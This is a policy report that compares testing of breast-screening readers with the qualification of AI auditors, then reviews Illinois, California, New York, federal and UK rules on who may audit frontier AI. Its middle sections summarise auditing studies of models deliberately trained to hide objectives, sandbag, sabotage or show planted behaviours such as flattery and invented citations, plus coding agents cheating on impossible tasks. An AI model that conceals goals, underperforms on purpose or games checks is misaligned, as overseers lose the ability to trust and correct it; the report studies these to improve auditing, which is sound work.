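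The test distinguishes beginners from experienced readers. In one set, 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers (Chen 2016, *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*).

### Test scores and real screening

A test can separate beginners from experts and still be a poor guide to differences among qualified staff. To check this for PERFORMS, the scheme's researchers compared the test results of 452 readers in England with their screening records for 2013 to 2016. The table compares the 56 readers the test flagged as "outliers" at least once in that period with the rest.

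| Real screening results | Outliers on the test | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14% | 17% |

The outliers recalled about as many women as the others but found fewer cancers. A gap of 0.7 per 1,000 is about one cancer a year for someone who reads the UK minimum of 1,500 women's images as first reader, and the second reader may catch it. The groups also overlap a lot. If detection rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen outlier would have a lower rate than a randomly chosen other reader only about 63% of the time. These differences justify offering outliers help, as the scheme does, but not dismissing anyone.

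Across all 452 readers, the correlation between test and real results was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for recall rates and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. The researchers called these correlations strong, but with a correlation of 0.18, only about 56% of readers who score above the median for cancer detection on the test also do so in real screening.

But three years of real results are a noisy measure of a reader's ability. Detection rates varied between readers with a standard deviation of 1.55 per 1,000. The detection rate of a reader with 4,500 first readings over the three years, the study's minimum, would vary by about 1.3 per 1,000 just from luck in which women had cancer. If everyone had read only that many, the test's correlation with readers' true detection rates would be about 0.34. Most presumably read more, so the true correlation is probably between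 0.18 and 0.34. PERFORMS is most useful because of this noise, since it can raise a concern years before a reader's own record would.

The study has weaknesses that could bias the result either way. Of the 706 readers invited, 124 refused to share their data, and weak readers had more reason to refuse. Test and screening results also came from the same years, so a reader who improved after a bad test score would have weakened the correlation.

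An earlier analysis, *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019), divided 447 readers into four groups by their detection and recall rates in real screening. Readers who found many cancers, including those who also recalled many women, had higher test scores than readers who found few and recalled many. The test therefore seems better at identifying readers who miss cancers than readers who raise false alarms.

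This may be because readers behave differently in a test. They know that no woman will have an unnecessary biopsy because of their answer, and that the set contains far more cancers than a normal day's work. Practice on such sets could teach them to flag too many normal mammograms. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a training set with immediate feedback and then read a second set. Their sensitivity rose by 11%, but their specificity fell by 18%. The second set had different images, which may explain part of the change.

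*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers before and after they first took part in test sets. Readers with higher sensitivity on the test improved their real detection rates more (a correlation of 0.69), and readers with higher specificity improved less (−0.53). Some readers may have improved simply because they started recalling more women. The PERFORMS organisers have tried to discourage such extra recalls with an optional set about features that do not need recall. Chen and colleagues reported that recall rates fell significantly among the 317 readers who took the tests before and after this set, but they had no comparison group.

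### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested AI auditing teams on a model whose hidden objective the researchers already knew. They had trained the model to do whatever it believed would earn high marks from the automated graders used in AI training, even when users would not want it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. They also trained the model to hide this objective.

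Four teams who knew none of this had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

One game cannot establish that access matters more than skill, although the result suggests it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. No team could try the task under both conditions, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again.

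Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* got around this problem by giving the same game to AI agents, which start afresh each time. To win, the agents mainly needed tools for examining the model's internal workings and a way to search its training data, which supports the view that access mattered. But even with these tools, a single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The human teams did better with similar access, so skill must matter as well. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so these rates may be too high.

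### Adding innocent models

The Marks game had only one model, and it was guilty, so the game could measure something like sensitivity but not the rate of false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, included innocent models in its own game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four people received five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests to hide some of their abilities. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each guilty model was guilty and no more than 50% confident that any innocent one was, and it had to give evidence that a referee could follow.

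The team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. It missed one of the guilty models and accused all three innocent ones. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which can bring out hidden abilities. It found the guilty model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average, and would do as badly as the team's first attempt about one time in five. Five models are therefore too few to show whether the team had any skill.

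An Anthropic exercise a month later went much better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Sam Bowman, a researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. Bowman had two hours to judge five models, three of them trained to sabotage work at the company, and he classified all five correctly. Guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

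Bowman used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model invents situations, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the result. Petri had produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Clear evidence against the other two was hard to find among the thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder bad behaviour. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A credential might try to test this kind of skill, which more access would not have replaced.

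Bowman took two hours to get five models right, while the UK team got two right in 240 person-hours. This doesn't show that he is the better auditor, because Anthropic's saboteur models had not been trained to hide what they did, whereas the UK's models came from an opposing team whose job was to fool the auditors. PERFORMS avoids this problem by giving every reader the same cases. So far, AI exercises have mostly used different faults, different time limits and very few auditors, so nobody can rank auditors across them.

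### Automated auditors

Tests with known answers can also measure an AI system's accuracy. According to Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography*, an AI reader detected 84% of the cancers in two PERFORMS sets in 2022, compared with 90% for human readers, but the difference was not significant. AI auditors are easier to study than human ones because researchers can run the same test on an AI auditor hundreds of times.

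*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of test models so far. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent questions a model and then offers up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if any guess is right, which is generous. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

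| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper that starts the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

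Some tools made the agent perform worse. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. When given Petri's summaries, the agent relied on them and asked fewer questions of its own. The three best tools did not require access to the model's internals.

Agents also often failed to use the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue a text of their choosing, they never tried. The same technique became the most successful once a helper wrote the texts for them. In other cases, agents saw the right evidence but misread it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents took this for ordinary flattery even though Petri's summaries described it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It is probably the best evidence so far that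 access to tools and skill in using them are separate requirements, though it comes from AI agents, and from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that current ones far surpass.

Detection also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. An auditor's score on such a test therefore depends heavily on who made the models.

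Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and later work suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from models with no planted behaviour. Under two sets of instructions, it correctly concluded in about half of its attempts that an ordinary Llama model had no hidden behaviour. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor reached that conclusion only 8% of the time. It usually claimed that the model was trying to maximise user engagement, which is vague enough to fit almost any chatbot.

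False alarms matter more when real faults are rare, as cancers are in breast screening. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an auditor detects 58% of these faults but also flags half of the sound models. Only about 11% of the models it flags would be faulty, compared with 10% of models chosen at random. The two rates come from different experiments and may not describe any real auditor, but a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

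### When government institutes test the same model

An auditor's credential would be worth little if two certified auditors examined the same model and reached different conclusions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has run three joint exercises that show how easily this happens. In the first, in late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores.

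| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after joint checks | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore at first measured a 10% error rate in mathematics, nearly three times the US figure, for the same model and questions. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After Singapore corrected its set-up, the gap almost vanished.

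The reading comprehension scores differed for another reason. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The US institute's higher score therefore partly reflects its testers' effort. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the two lower scores would have been falsely reassuring.

The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network describes it in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), under its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The third exercise examined agents, which use tools and take many steps. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report that human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same run was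 harmful. For instance, it was not always clear whether an agent had leaked private information when it sent a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to judge.

AI judges did worse. One disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases and the other in 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and they were usually too lenient. Those rates are worse than they sound, because humans passed about 35% of the runs, and a judge that passed 35% at random would disagree with them only about 45% of the time. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

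Small differences in method appeared to matter less in the cybersecurity part of the exercise. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success rates, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process added almost no successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. But 13% or 40% of failed attempts, depending on the model, showed signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A good evaluator reads enough transcripts to notice such faults before reporting that a model lacks an ability.

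Automating the whole audit does not remove the disagreement. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure how often coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor records of the target model's behaviour on a related benchmark, one average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of the benchmark alone produced most of that increase. When they gave the auditor a real software project as inspiration, another score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. The target model was the same each time. Three AI judges who scored the results agreed only moderately, with coefficients of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

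### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults in AI models so that they know what auditors should find, but the planting may not always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The other six may show the behaviour weakly, but an auditor who reported finding nothing in one of them might lose marks for a correct answer. PERFORMS uses biopsies and three years of follow-up to prevent this, but AI models have no equivalent of a biopsy.

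Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planted faults can also be harder to find, as in the UK game, where the builders were trying to win. Nobody knows which kind of test better represents the models that auditors will meet in practice. Breast-screening tests avoid this problem because they use images from real patients.

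AI researchers can use real faults too, if someone has already found them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested whether AI models could find known errors in BIXBench, a collection of data-analysis tasks in biology. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 46% of them from the task descriptions alone and 67% when it also saw summaries of agents' attempts. Five models together found 83% and 88%, respectively. But a list of known errors is probably incomplete. The percentages are consistent with a list of 24 errors, and Gemini reported 105 problems in the second test, so most of its reports were either false alarms or real errors that nobody had noticed. The score cannot distinguish between the two, so an unusually good auditor could look careless.

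Leaks are a bigger threat to AI auditing tests than to medical ones. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and the list of planted behaviours so that others could use them, and the UK team also released its models. A human candidate could look up the answers, and an AI auditor's training data may include them. Leaked questions have already distorted a royal college examination, but the colleges can write new ones with little work. A new set of test models takes expert work and computing time, and each human auditor can use it only once.

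Even in a secret test, auditors know that there may be something to find. Bowman knew that some of the five models might be saboteurs, and read the transcripts with that in mind. An auditor who has examined 30 sound models in a row may read less closely, as mammogram readers might if they saw only normal images. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check during an ordinary shift. A developer could slip an altered model into an auditor's normal work without saying when, although the auditor would have to agree to this in advance, and someone would have to make sure the altered model was never released.

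## US law on who may audit frontier AI developers

No US law or bill on frontier AI requires auditors to pass an examination in AI safety, though a test with known answers would be one way to choose them. An Illinois law requires yearly outside audits from 2028 and lets developers choose their auditors. California will register AI auditors and designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), though no developer has to hire one. A federal bill would license IVOs and revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe.

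### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further by requiring an annual outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, published by the law firm Skadden.

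The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire a third party to check whether the developer has met the act's requirements for safety plans, including following the plan it published. The auditor examines the company and does not have to test any models.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

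Read literally, the competence clause requires a firm to have worked with such experts before, but not to assign any of them to the current audit. The audit report must, however, list everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign it.

No official approves the auditor in advance. If the state's attorney general later concluded that a developer had hired an incompetent auditor, the most likely remedy would be to sue the developer for failing to have the audit the act requires. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act provides no penalty for the auditor.

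The attorney general would also have trouble spotting a poor audit, because the act entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the report. A lawsuit could presumably force the developer to hand over the rest, but the state would first need a reason to suspect the auditor.

### Whether anyone can do the work

Three weeks after the signing, James and Chase Malackowski argued in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the act "describes a profession that does not exist". They wrote that AI auditors have no licence, certificate, register or disciplinary board, and that Illinois had not created any of these. The two co-founded AIQA Global, which sells AI governance and assurance, so they would probably benefit from the accredited profession they recommend.

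Opponents of regulation had made much the same claim. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which opposed California's register of auditors, called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Each side had its own reason to stress how little AI auditing exists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

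The claim is right about credentials, but the prediction that nobody can do the audits is overstated. Illinois requires the auditor to be a competent organisation but does not require membership in a profession. Large accounting firms already check companies against written control frameworks, and METR and Apollo Research know how frontier models fail. Few companies are likely to need an audit, so a few organisations that combine these skills could audit them all.

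The Malackowskis acknowledge both groups, but mistakenly call the research relationships that many evaluation laboratories have with developers "the one arrangement the statute forbids". The act forbids a financial interest, not a research relationship, and it explicitly allows developers to pay their auditors. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, seems at least as eligible as an accounting firm that charges for them.

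The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is a bigger difficulty. In the US it usually refers to the rules accountants follow when they audit financial statements, and frontier safety plans have no equivalent. Accountants also have attestation standards for reporting on other subjects. These would help an auditor check that a developer ran the tests it promised, which is the kind of check Illinois mostly requires. They would not help much in judging whether the tests were good.

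The column compares Illinois with the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which it says built a profession around audits. But New York had licensed certified public accountants since 1896, so Congress could rely on an existing profession. Illinois has no such profession to rely on, which supports the Malackowskis' concern better than their own account of the history does.

### California's register of auditors

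California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organization (IVO). Legislators rewrote both bills several times, so early descriptions of them are no longer accurate.

Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029, which is an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor gives California's Government Operations Agency its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The agency then issues the auditor a number. The act does not require the agency to check an applicant's competence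 before issuing the number, and the register must carry a notice that listing is not an endorsement.

One item on the form comes close to covering predictive validity. It requires the auditor's operating procedure to explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of its methods, but it doesn't require the auditor to make such claims.

Once registered, an auditor must ensure that the people on each audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" the audit requires. A team can therefore combine someone who understands corporate controls with someone who understands models, but the auditor decides whether its own team is qualified. The agency may investigate if someone reports a violation and can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

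Most struggling British GPs came to notice through complaints, but an AI audit has no patients to complain, and a developer is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient. The most useful reports would probably come from the auditor's own staff, and AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations.

Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the act's rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. An accountancy licence is therefore the only personal credential with legal weight in California's system, though it is little evidence that its holder understands AI. The accountants' code requires them to be competent in the work they accept, so a firm would still need people who know the subject.

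### Independent verification organisations

California's *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

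The agency will have to decide how much expertise is enough. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things about AI systems that few outsiders do, but their employers may later be assessed.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The designation is therefore voluntary, like US board certification, and will matter only if customers, insurers or courts give it weight. According to the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis, several bills had proposed independent AI audits, but California had not yet required them. An early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier models included yearly audits, but the final version did not. Illinois does require frontier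 audits but, unlike California, has hardly any rules for auditors.

### Fathom and the early version of SB 813

SB 813 originally made designation much more valuable. The April 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer and users would have been protected from lawsuits unless they had acted intentionally.

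Fathom, which promoted the bill, hoped to issue these certificates itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called Fathom "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise and counted itself among them. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one organisation, but a coalition of opponents doubted whether any except perhaps Fathom could meet the bill's requirements.

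The analysts also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have an incentive to lower their standards, as rival medical boards do. The incentive would have been stronger for AI certifiers, because developers would have been buying legal protection, and the easiest certificate to get would have protected them as well as the strictest.

Legislators gradually removed the legal shield that made the certificate so valuable. The Judiciary Committee first reduced it to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards, and amendments in August dropped the commission too. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

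Fathom was still the bill's sponsor in July 2026, but the final law does not guarantee that an IVO will have customers or that those customers will have legal protection. If Fathom applies to become an IVO, it will be seeking a status it helped create, much as medical boards promote the certificates they sell. The state can limit this conflict of interest by writing criteria that several unrelated organisations could meet.

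### New York's proposal

The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July, would require large frontier developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier, provided that neither side had a financial stake in the other. After that, verifiers would need state approval. The bill sets no competence requirement for the years before 2029, which makes it initially weaker than the Illinois act.

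From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers that a state office had accredited. The office would require a verifier's staff to have expertise in both corporate compliance and frontier model safety. None of the other texts names both kinds of expertise. The verifier would publish its own summary, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes both the summary and the redacted report.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

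The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, contains the most detailed plan. The bill had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

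One of the two outside checks the bill would create is a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would not need a licence, and the competence clause is nearly identical to the one in Illinois. The drafters replaced "auditing standards" with "auditing approaches", perhaps to avoid the accountants' term.

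Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed IVO. The compliance auditor would check whether a developer had followed its safety plan, while the IVO would judge whether the plan and the developer's safeguards were adequate. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

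A developer's safeguards would be "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. An IVO would therefore have to estimate how much good a model might do as well as how likely it was to help someone build a weapon. AI safety evaluators have little experience of estimating benefits. A very useful model could also pass despite a risk that the same IVO would reject in a less useful one.

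To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would have to cover:

- its benchmarks, technologies and methods;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors;
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the assessments.

The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Every part of the plan would also have to be "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assessed were acceptably safe. No choice of staff or benchmarks can ensure that, so the Under Secretary would have to interpret the clause loosely or reject every applicant.

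Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the licensing standard were so strict that nobody met it, the largest developers would escape this assessment and need only the compliance audit.

Independence would be hard to define as well. Illinois bars a financial interest between an auditor and the developer it audits. An IVO would have to be independent of the whole industry, even though developers would hire it. The bill leaves the details to regulations and requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

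### Losing a licence over an unsafe model

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for a misleading plan, serious departures from the plan, lost independence, obsolete methods or a breach of its other duties. These grounds are familiar in professional regulation, except perhaps obsolete methods, which would act as a kind of recertification without a fixed schedule. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, which is a much less common ground.

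The IVO could keep its licence only by proving that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections. It would also have to prove that the failure resulted from the developer not making those corrections, and not from any weakness in the IVO's work.

| What the IVO did | What the developer did | Result for the IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the fault | Nothing | Loses its licence |
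| Reported the fault but recommended no correction | Left the fault in place | Loses its licence |
| Reported the fault and recommended a correction that was too weak | Made the correction | Loses its licence |
| Reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction | Did not make it | Keeps its licence |

The rule applies whether or not anyone is harmed, because the question is whether the safeguards were adequate. It makes no exception for faults that no competent assessor could have found. The wording is also unclear, since the bill has IVOs assess developers' plans and safeguards but never defines what it means to "verify" a model.

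The early version of SB 813 had a similar list of grounds, including that a certified model had caused significant harm. California's final law instead directs the agency to consider an IVO's own conduct, such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

Judging IVOs by results has some appeal. Developers would choose their own IVO, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and the threat of losing its licence would discourage that. The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so losing its licence would be the main risk for a careless IVO. And since nobody has shown how to test an evaluator's competence in advance, it is reasonable to judge the work by how it turned out.

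However, results depend heavily on luck when an IVO has few clients. Suppose a good IVO assesses two developers and each year has a 5% chance per developer of missing a serious fault that later comes to light. If one such miss is enough to lose its licence, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of losing it within five years. A weak IVO that misses faults twice as often has a 65% chance. If good and weak IVOs were equally common, about 62% of those that lost their licences would be weak, compared with 50% if the government revoked licences at random. These rates are invented, but they illustrate the same problem as judging a surgeon by a handful of deaths.

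The rule would also penalize an IVO for missed faults but not for false alarms. An IVO could protect itself by reporting every conceivable problem and recommending the most cautious correction for each, like a mammogram reader who calls every woman back for more tests. A developer could respond by hiring an IVO that reports fewer problems. The pressures to report too much and too little might partly offset each other, but nothing in the bill ensures that they balance.

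Deciding that a model's safeguards had failed would also be difficult. The Under Secretary could check an IVO's findings by ordering another assessment, but government institutes testing the same model have reached different results because they set up their tests differently, so an IVO could lose its licence over a disagreement about methods. Alternatively, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke any licence if only two or three IVOs existed and their clients had no alternative. Giving IVOs a defence if they had used the best available methods would remove much of the unfairness, but courts would then have to decide which methods were best.

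### Anthropic's draft and the White House Accord

Anthropic's position on licensing seems to have softened during 2026. In June it proposed mandatory independent evaluation and suggested that government explore "a licensing system to qualify evaluators", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. It also proposed public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

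On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, but this concession did not cover licences.

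The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can explore licensing without requiring it. One argument for waiting is that, if Cotra is right that the methods are unsettled, licensing now might commit evaluators to poor methods or protect the few organisations that started early. But without licensing, no official could stop an unqualified evaluator before it started work. Anthropic would be one of the companies choosing evaluators, so it has an interest in keeping that choice.

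Several large companies will hire auditors before any of these qualification rules takes effect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

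The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards arrive, and those standards cover the companies' controls rather than the auditors' skills. The choice of auditors could still have a lasting effect, because Illinois will require auditors with "demonstrated competence" a year later. A firm that has already audited OpenAI or Google will find it easier to meet that requirement, even if its first audit was poor.

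### Qualifying organisations and individuals

All of these texts apply their competence criteria mainly to organisations rather than to individual auditors. A lone auditor could register in California, but would do so as a business and without taking an examination.

| Law or bill | Who judges competence before the audit | What the auditor must have |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Experience of working with frontier safety experts |
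| California AB 1405 | The auditor | A team with the necessary skills between them |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | A state agency | Expert staff, suitable methods and independence |
| New York A. 11636, from 2029 | A state office | Staff with compliance and technical expertise |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Experience of working with frontier safety experts |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | The Commerce Department | An adequate plan, including staff qualifications |

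Several of the conflict-of-interest rules, however, apply to individuals. In California, a registered auditor may not assign to an audit anyone who had significant responsibility for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the developer while auditing it. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose the conflicts of everyone involved. New York's state office could temporarily stop people who leave a verifier from joining a developer.

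This division is understandable. A CV shows an employer where someone worked last year, but no comparable document shows whether that person can tell when a model is sandbagging. Evaluators also work in teams, and requiring every member to be an expert in everything would exclude good teams.

An organisation can keep its status after its best people leave. This is a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for large hospitals, because a team of six can lose much of its expertise when one person resigns. The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection, because an IVO could lose its licence if its staffing departed seriously from its plan. Illinois grants no status that it could withdraw, so a developer would have to notice the change itself when rehiring the firm.

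The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provisions require a list of the people involved in an audit and the lead auditor's signature. Regulators could begin to compare individual auditors' records if they kept those names and later recorded which audits had missed a serious problem, but neither text requires anyone to do so.

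## The UK plan for an AI assurance profession

American rules on AI auditing mostly assess the competence of organisations, while the UK government has chosen to start with individuals. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to support a new AI assurance profession. A year later, the consortium it set up was still writing a code of ethics and a list of the skills the profession needs, and the government had decided to abolish the department. The plan covers all kinds of AI, and most of it was designed for people who check ordinary business systems rather than those who test frontier models.

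### A profession meant to help an industry grow

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. It includes checking a bank's lending software for bias as well as testing whether a model can hack. DSIT counted 524 companies in the UK market, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought that contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year. When the consortium launched, Sue Daley of the trade association techUK spoke of six-fold growth over a decade, about a third of the increase DSIT thought possible.

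DSIT wanted assurance to make businesses confident enough to adopt AI. But a credential can raise customers' confidence without making auditors better, and customers who trust a poor audit may be worse off than those who had none. DSIT acknowledged that the quality of the services on sale was unclear. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

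### People, processes or firms

DSIT considered three ways to improve quality.

| Route | What earns approval | Main difficulties, according to DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person, through certification or registration | Depends on training and qualifications that are still developing; the profession's boundaries are unclear |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way of auditing for bias | Slow and expensive; good practice is still changing |
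| Accreditation | A firm | Few standards to judge firms against; firms offer very different services |

For individuals, DSIT distinguished between certification, in which a person builds up expertise in a subject, and registration, in which an industry authority checks their existing skills and experience against a professional standard. This kind of registration is much stricter than California's register, which lists any auditor who supplies the required information.

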